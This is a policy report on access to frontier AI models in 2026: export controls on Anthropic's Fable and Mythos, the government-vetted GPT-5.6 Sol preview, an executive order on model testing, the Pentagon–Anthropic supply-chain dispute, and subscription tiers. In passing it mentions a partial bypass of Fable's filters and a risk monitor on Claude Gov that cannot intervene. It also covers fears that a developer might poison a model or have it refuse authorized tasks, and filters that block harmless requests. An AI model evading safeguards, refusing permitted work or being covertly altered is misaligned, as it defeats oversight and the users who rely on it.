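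The letter cited two legal provisions. One covers uses by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use for the models. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

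The regulations also treat a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. According to the essay, a Fable user probably receives no such release, because the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016, the department took the view that potential access to a technology does not count, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

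The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. But distillation is laborious, and the regulations already allow a similar risk. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet giving a foreigner the compiled program in the United States is not a deemed export.

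The legal case for restricting access is much stronger for weights, which are the technology itself. It would have justified restricting the few foreign employees who handle Fable's weights, but probably not the millions of people who only send it prompts.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. It disputed that access is an export and argued that the models and their answers are informational materials, a category that some trade laws protect. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have settled the question. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

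### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol while the administration built a system for testing new models. The request involved no license requirement. It was the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release.

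On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. About 20 partners got access, some through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to Quartz. The preview covered only the United States, according to the headline of AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI said publicly that it had chosen "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only sent officials a list. But in a staff memo obtained by The Information, Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that officials approved each name individually. The memo is better evidence than the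 public statement, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees.

OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the surest way to reach a wide release. Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a company whose launch worried the administration. Officials hardly needed to threaten OpenAI, and no public evidence shows that they did.

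CAISI tested Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the agency's questions, according to Quartz. The model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had attracted scrutiny. After what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth", OpenAI made "many changes", he said in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is unclear what those changes were. The public got the models on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners did.

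### What the executive order asks of developers

The administration's plan for testing new models came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, before either case began. He was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

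Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. The three agencies were to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, which houses CAISI.

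The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".

The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development met the definition. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

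In the order, the 30-day period comes before the company releases the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The partners then get early access, and the order sets no maximum length for it. A company that followed the whole procedure could keep a model from the public for considerably longer than 30 days, but the order doesn't require it to.

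The order is voluntary in that a developer who ignores its framework breaks no rule. Its third section states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick imposed a license requirement under a different law, and the order's assurance did not protect Anthropic.

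On 1 July, after lifting the restrictions, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording sounds much like preclearance.

GPT-5.6 did not go through the framework either, because the framework did not yet exist, as OpenAI's executives told reporters on the day of the preview. The White House had used the order's idea of jointly chosen partners but had not followed its procedure. The order's tests also cover only hacking, while officials examining Sol were interested in biology as well.

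Law firms saw problems even with the order as written. Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as "voluntary in form" but pointed to the system it sets up, including the secret benchmarks. Wilson Sonsini noted that the government will share test results only "as appropriate", and that a developer would have little ability to challenge a designation based on classified evidence.

One provision of the order could widen access by directing CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Many such organizations were too small to meet Anthropic's criterion for choosing Glasswing partners.

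### Who checked the lists

That June, the government approved about 20 partners to use GPT-5.6 and roughly 100 organizations to use Mythos 5. It doesn't appear to have published either list. Reporters saw Lutnick's letter about Mythos, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time".

The public knows which two offices asked for the GPT-5.6 preview, but not which official approved each customer, what the criteria were, or whether anyone was turned down. No public information shows that a court, Congress or any independent body had a role in checking either list. OpenAI knew who was on its list, but it could hardly be an impartial judge of the officials whose approval it needed for the launch.

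On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick about the first case, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access and on what criteria. They also asked whether his department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had skipped the public notice that the export law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They requested a reply by 26 June, but it is unclear whether they got one.

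A secret list lets officials favor companies that support the administration and leave out their competitors. There is no evidence that they did this in June, and a 13-day advantage would not have been worth much to most companies. Early access could be valuable with a longer preview or a stronger model, and outsiders would have no way to detect favoritism.

### Security, competition and allies

Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic warned in the spring about Mythos's hacking abilities. If someone defeated Fable's filters completely, anyone with a subscription could use it as an expert hacker. On 12 June, three days after the launch, officials had a report of a partial bypass and may not have known how far the method would extend. Stopping access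 for a few days while they found out was a defensible precaution.

The form of the suspension is harder to defend. A rule based on nationality lets an American criminal use the model but excludes a hospital in Manchester. The suspension also lasted much longer than checking the Amazon report should have taken, if Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things. The preview of GPT-5.6 was better designed, because officials raised their concerns before the launch and nobody lost a tool they were already using.

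Sacks objected on different grounds. He wrote that Trump had chosen to win the global AI race by being pro-innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On this view, holding back American models gives foreign competitors time to catch up and gives customers a reason to try foreign models. Two delays of under three weeks would not have made much difference to that race, but routine delays of that length might.

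Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. OpenAI's statement focused more on ending the arrangement than on what should replace it, although Altman told staff that he wanted a more sustainable approach for future releases.

US allies had some of the strongest grounds for complaint. Lutnick's letter did not distinguish between them and the countries that the military-intelligence rule was written for. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the British public lost access on the same terms as the Russian public. Mythos 5 returned on 26 June for a set of US organizations. Four days later, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about the rest of the Glasswing program, including its international members. The first group to get GPT-5.6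 also included no companies from allied countries.

An ally could reasonably conclude that any service it builds on an American model depends on the decisions of a single department in Washington. That is a reason to keep a second supplier, or to pay for a weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off. But allies also benefit if American officials keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, and they had access to both public models by 9 July.

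### From July to December

Both models were available to the public by the order's 1 August deadline. It is unclear whether the agencies finished the framework on time, or whether officials had any say over which organizations got GPT-6 Astra first in September. Anthropic still reviews applicants for its top cybersecurity tier together with the US government.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

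Its reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves. They do not specify who gets a new model first, how long the government may delay a release, or whether it must publish the names of approved customers. An auditor could in principle check whether a company had followed its own rules for choosing early users, but only if the company had written such rules and the auditor's instructions covered them.

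Trump also promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). This puts an intelligence chief in charge of AI oversight while the intelligence agencies are potential customers for the strongest models.

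As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed the kind of law Anthropic asked for in June. The Commerce Department could still try to restrict a model overnight with another "is informed" letter, and a company that received one would have to comply first and argue about its legality later.

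## Defense and intelligence customers

Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy frontier models under their own contracts, run them on networks that outsiders can't reach, and agree to usage rules that differ from other customers'. Most of this stays out of public view, but a good deal of it became public in 2026 because a dispute over two of those rules between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, led to a court case.

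### What the Pentagon bought

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. That December the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers its staff commercial models for everyday work, starting with Google's Gemini.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. That began in June 2024. The Department of War's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District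 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, is the fullest public account of what a military customer gets.

### A model its developer cannot watch

Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and delivers through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June and said they refused less often when handling classified material. Ordinary safeguards can interfere with government work. In 2025, for example, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

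Lin's order describes which of commercial Claude's protections remain on Claude Gov. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy that customers agree to is looser than the commercial one. In January 2026 it allowed the department to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

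The policy is only a contract, and Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department or its main contractor has deployed it. To change anything, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and the cloud provider test before anyone uses it in operations.

So Anthropic knows roughly as little about what happens to Claude Gov as Meta does about a model that people have downloaded. The military also has much broader permissions than a private penetration tester, who has to pass Anthropic's checks before Claude will write exploits for her. The military's policy already covered offensive operations. There is no public information on how readily Claude Gov complies with such requests or which commercial Claude each version corresponds to.

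### Two exceptions

The dispute grew out of talks in the fall of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, while the talks continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

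Amodei defended the surveillance exception by arguing that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a picture of each person's life across the whole population. On weapons, he accepted that fully autonomous systems might one day be vital to national defense, but thought current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

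In a statement quoted by WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Parnell said that mass surveillance is illegal, but Amodei was worried about the kinds that are legal. If the government may buy location data and feed it to a model, a clause permitting all lawful uses permits that too, whatever the department currently intends. A spokesman's assurance also doesn't bind his successors, whereas a contract would at least have bound the department for its term.

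The department's better argument was about control. It did not want a supplier to have a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, described a 4 December meeting with Anthropic's leaders in a declaration he wrote during the lawsuit. He said they told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would accept that in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a supplier has some power over a customer if only the supplier can grant exceptions to its policy.

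The two limits Anthropic was defending are easy to overrate, because the company could not have detected a violation. They depended on the department's honesty or on someone inside reporting a breach. But a written prohibition does give an uneasy officer or lawyer something to cite.

### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help move the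 department to another supplier.

At 3:47pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from hosting Claude for anyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) told customers that the law gave him no such power, and that a designation could cover only the use of Claude on the department's own contracts.

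The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems. Hegseth relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

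Other agencies had acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its government-wide AI service, the Treasury dropped it within a week, and State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. But in late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

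### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California over the first statute and in Washington over the second, the 2018 act. The second suit was filed separately because challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Her injunction restored the situation before Trump's post but did not require the department to use Claude. The administration then removed the label and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department gets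 AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin's final ruling in August was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. By then the government had dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin noted that many defense suppliers could put something unwanted into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in its questions and its public refusal. She concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a statute aimed at adversaries. Michael had also written the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The ruling also covered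 eight other agencies, including the Treasury, State and Homeland Security, that had cut Anthropic off on Trump's orders.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considers authorized. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision and no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions. It held that the question under the 2018 act is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

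The rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, but they take very different views of the same facts. Lin treated Anthropic's ability to train a new version as an ordinary feature of buying software, while the majority in Washington found it enough to create a risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also counted past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed.

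The majority's reasoning applies too broadly. Every developer in this market trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could meet the test as soon as a defense secretary objected to a refusal. In an October brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials similarly argued that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The majority's reply is that judges are badly placed to second-guess a defense secretary about which software he can rely on. That would justify letting him choose another supplier, which nobody disputed, but it is a weaker reason to let him forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department.

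On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

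The court does not appear to have decided by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on defense work, while the rest of the government can buy it. It is unclear how much the military still uses Claude. The department originally planned to remove it within 180 days of 5 March, by the start of September, but lawsuits interrupted that schedule, and the removal was reportedly still going on at the time of the September ruling.

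### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order already applied to those suppliers as well. xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work a few days earlier, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

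OpenAI's terms are the best known. Sam Altman said the department had agreed to two principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the agreement included them. These sound very close to Anthropic's two exceptions. But as OpenAI described the deal, the company accepted lawful use as the general standard and relied on existing law and on technical safeguards it would run itself. Anthropic wanted the department to promise not to do certain things even if they were legal.

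In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and OpenAI's approach has an advantage over his. If the safeguards work on classified systems, they could stop a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic could only have complained afterwards, and only if it found out. But the safeguards would have to recognize surveillance from individual requests, which may look like routine data analysis, and outsiders can't check whether they do. Google and xAI do not appear to have published their contracts, so it isn't known whether either negotiated limits of its own.

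Two weeks after OpenAI's deal, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### Whether the military gets better models earlier

People often assume that governments have secret models well ahead of anything on sale. The dates that are public mostly point the other way.

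Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified customers on 9 November. It reached GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government work, 21 days later, on 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). It was the first Mythos model available there. Apple, JPMorganChase and the other first Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, so a security team that could only work in GovCloud waited nearly eight months longer for a model of this class.

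Even now, only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's verification can use Mythos on GovCloud, and only for cyber defense. GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on work covered by ITAR, the American rules on exporting military technology. Defense contractors do much of that work, and the designation lets the Pentagon forbid them to use Claude on its contracts. The contractors best suited to the service may therefore be unable to use it for their main customer.

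The delay probably comes from routine checks that ordinary businesses can skip. Government clouds need special certification, and Amazon says American citizens operate this one. On the Pentagon's own systems, officials and cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

Contractors could get around the delay. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does a lot of government work, joined Anthropic's limited program for Mythos Preview. One of its analysts used the model to review eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

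The evidence for early government access also concerns Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave access to government partners. According to April news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. Judge Lin treated these reports as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur, and the government gave her no evidence explaining the contradiction. Her order records neither a confirmation nor a denial from the NSA.

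If the reports are right, the NSA had Mythos Preview almost two months before the public got Fable 5 in June. As far as is publicly known, the agency did not get the model before the companies Anthropic picked. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another was banning the company. It is unclear how officials reconciled the two, or whether the NSA used Mythos to repair its own systems or to attack other people's. Using it for attacks would matter much more, given how good the model was at hacking.

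Other cases are mixed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, vetted private security companies could use it but government agencies could not. In June, federal agencies on the Commerce Department's approved list got Mythos 5 back five days before ordinary customers got Fable. These cases don't show which models run on classified networks, where a developer could install a model without announcing it. Claude Gov was in use for about three months before Anthropic announced it.

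### Other states

Much less is known about other governments. There appears to be no public record of which frontier models Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ or its armed forces use, or of whether their contracts contain anything like Anthropic's two exceptions. NATO reportedly joined Project Glasswing in June, which would give it access for defensive purposes only. China's military can't buy the leading American models openly. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, including some that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Downloadable models are harder to withhold. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight model Llama, although Llama's license prohibited military use.

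## Businesses and the general public

Companies and individuals with paid Claude plans have been able to use Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, since 9 November 2026. Government security teams working in Amazon's GovCloud got Mythos three weeks later. Ordinary customers get the full model for most kinds of work, but Anthropic's filters, their plan and, in large companies, their employer's settings limit what they can do with it.

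### What Fable passes to weaker models

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its hacking abilities blocked, though it could have held back the whole model until it was satisfied with its protections against hacking. Dianne Penn, who heads project management for Anthropic's research, said the company wanted people with other uses to have the model as soon as possible, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal. At first, Opus 4.8 answered every request blocked on Fable 5, but the newer Opus 5 now answers those about biology.

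Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and high-risk security work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Few customers need to write exploits, but the restriction on biology is much broader. A plant geneticist with no interest in weapons can expect Opus 5 to answer many of her questions instead of Fable, unless she gets through Anthropic's verification program for life scientists. She can't easily find out how much she loses by this, because Anthropic publishes a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable.

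In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and about 40% fewer for biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the blocks it removed had been false alarms.

That is plausible, because Anthropic had tightened the filters after the June suspension and they were blocking many harmless coding requests. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. If the company measured both reductions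 the same way, those users now encounter about a sixth as many cybersecurity blocks as they did in the summer.

But a customer can't tell from a percentage reduction how often blocks happen, and Anthropic's figures include neither the share of requests that Fable blocks nor the share of blocks that are mistakes. The company also measured in its own apps, so a business that uses the API for security software may have a very different experience.

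### A company's account and a private one

Everyone pays the same list price for Fable 5.2 on the API, and individuals can open API accounts too. TecAdmin (2026) lists the price for batches, which are jobs that can wait, as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, half the usual rate. Anyone on the API can also buy fast mode.

Access through subscriptions is less equal. From July, Max subscribers could spend half of their allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers had to pay separately. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that Anthropic treated Team Premium seats like Max plans and Team Standard seats like Pro plans, which got a single $100 credit before they had to pay API prices. Anthropic also cut the overall limits by a third. Earlier that month, standard seats on the Enterprise plan included Fable 5 only if the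 employer turned on paid credits, according to La Opinión's *Anthropic implementará restricciones de uso en Claude Fable 5* (2026). An office worker at a large company could therefore have less access to the model than a hobbyist with a Max plan. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists the plans that include the model but not how much use each plan covers.

OpenAI publishes more detail. ChatGPT has three parts: ordinary chat, Work, which is an agent for longer jobs, and Codex, which is for programming. In chat, GPT-6 Astra is called GPT-6 Pro. The allowances below come from OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and, for chat on the Pro plans, Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*. They date from September to mid-November, just before GPT-6.2. The last column shows who can use Ultrafast, OpenAI's fastest mode,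 with the 6.2 models, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Plan | GPT-6 Pro messages in chat | Astra messages in Work and Codex | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus ($20 a month) | None | About 5–45 per five hours | No |
| Pro, $100 | 50 a week | No five-hour limit | No |
| Pro, $200 | 200 a week | No five-hour limit | Sol only, in Codex |
| Business Standard | 15 a month | About 5–45 per five hours | No |
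| Business Premium | 50 a week | No five-hour limit | No |

All of these plans also have an overall usage allowance, and the chat message limit is shared with an older model. Even so, an individual on the $200 plan can send GPT-6 Pro more than fifty times as many chat messages as an employee with a Business Standard seat. The $500 Pro plan offers Ultrafast with both Astra and Sol, and some Enterprise customers can get Ultrafast under their contracts. Business users who use up their allowance can continue on purchased credits if their employer permits it.

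Large companies get better terms on data, more control over how their staff use the model, and products that individuals can't buy. These matter more than the number of messages each employee can send.

Some eligible business customers are exempt from Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable traffic, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among those testing the version that leaves the records in their own systems. Private subscribers can't negotiate such terms. Under the consumer terms that Anthropic introduced in 2025, individuals choose whether the company may train on their conversations. If they agree, it can keep those conversations for up to five years. Its business plans were exempt from these terms. Google also uses data from free users of its API to improve its products, according to TecAdmin.

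A company can also limit what its employees' AI does and who can use it. OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators restrict Astra to approved websites and applications and manage its uploads and downloads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that Astra was off by default in these workspaces at launch and would not switch on automatically after two weeks. Employees could not use it until the workspace owner enabled it for everyone or for particular roles.

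Fine-tuning seems to give businesses little advantage at the frontier. In 2024 Anthropic let Amazon's cloud customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, and OpenAI let developers fine-tune GPT-4o. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 doesn't offer fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether any customer has negotiated it privately. Anthropic also now stops all API customers from editing Claude's earlier context, which some people had done to extract its reasoning.

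The clearest privilege for large customers is Claude Security, a code scanner that lets Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 without verification. It also checks for new flaws as the code changes and tracks whether they have been fixed.

On Anthropic's test of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said it had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures in scans of Firefox. A bank on the Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan its own code without justifying the use to anyone, but it receives only the scanner's results. A freelance programmer who wants Mythos to check her clients' code has to apply for Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers in Anthropic's security program. If Anthropic accepts her, she can question the model directly.

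### Who got Astra, and in what order

OpenAI had promised paying subscribers access to GPT-6 Astra within days of its launch on 3 September 2026, but many expected it sooner. Sam Altman apologized for the "messy rollout" and said OpenAI would start with Pro subscribers "as usual", according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. The company gave eligible subscribers a free reset of their usage limits on each of the first two days.

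Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans began getting Astra a day after the launch, and Plus subscribers a few hours after that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. The rollout was gradual, so some accounts waited longer. Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Work and Codex. Developers got it through the API at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

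The selected organizations got Astra about a day before the first subscribers on a $20 plan did. Some employees of large companies probably got it later than those subscribers because their administrators had not yet switched it on.

Free users and subscribers to Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, did not get it, and OpenAI gave no date for when they might. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* points out that free users never received GPT-5.6 Sol either. About a month after Sol's launch, OpenAI gave them Luna, a lighter model from the same family.

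On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to API customers, apparently without giving selected organizations early access. Business customers could also choose it, while Enterprise and Edu workspaces again had to turn it on. OpenAI labeled the ChatGPT version a preview and kept ordinary chat on the existing models. Its announcement did not mention the Free or Go plans.

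GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than its predecessor on the API, matching Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra. OpenAI claims Sol came within half a point of Astra on the FrontierCode 2.0 coding test, so developers with small budgets may lose very little by choosing Sol for some kinds of work.

Like Fable, the new Astra has limits on security work. OpenAI rates both 6.2 models at its Critical level for cybersecurity and has acknowledged that their tighter safeguards restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and testing.

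Google also reserves its best model for people who pay. In the Gemini app, Gemini 4 Carbon is available only on the expensive AI Ultra plan. But Google has made the lighter Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in its search engine's AI Mode and offers it on the free tier of its API, so people who pay nothing are still getting much better models. By Google's figures, Hydrogen completed 57% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, compared with 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September.

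### Strategy, law and politics

The only filters Anthropic names for Fable 5.2 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A user who asks how to outmaneuver a rival company, find a gap in a regulation or win over undecided committee members therefore gets an answer from the full model, as a Mythos customer would.

These abilities could help someone seeking power a great deal. Most people who take over an institution do it with plans, legal arguments and allies, and relatively few need an exploit. But advice on these things is useful to nearly everyone, including the people trying to stop them, and it would be very hard to filter because the same question can come from a campaign manager, a journalist or a student. Anthropic's refusal training may still lead both Fable and Mythos to decline an openly criminal request, such as a plan to falsify an election result.

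Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules on political use. Anthropic's policy broadly prohibited campaign and lobbying material until September 2025, when the company narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for a campaign. Users may therefore generally write a speech or a policy memo with its models, but not build a system that picks out individual voters and tailors messages to them. OpenAI's October 2025 rules were stricter and prohibited political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference. They also prohibited tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional was involved. Either company may have revised its wording since.

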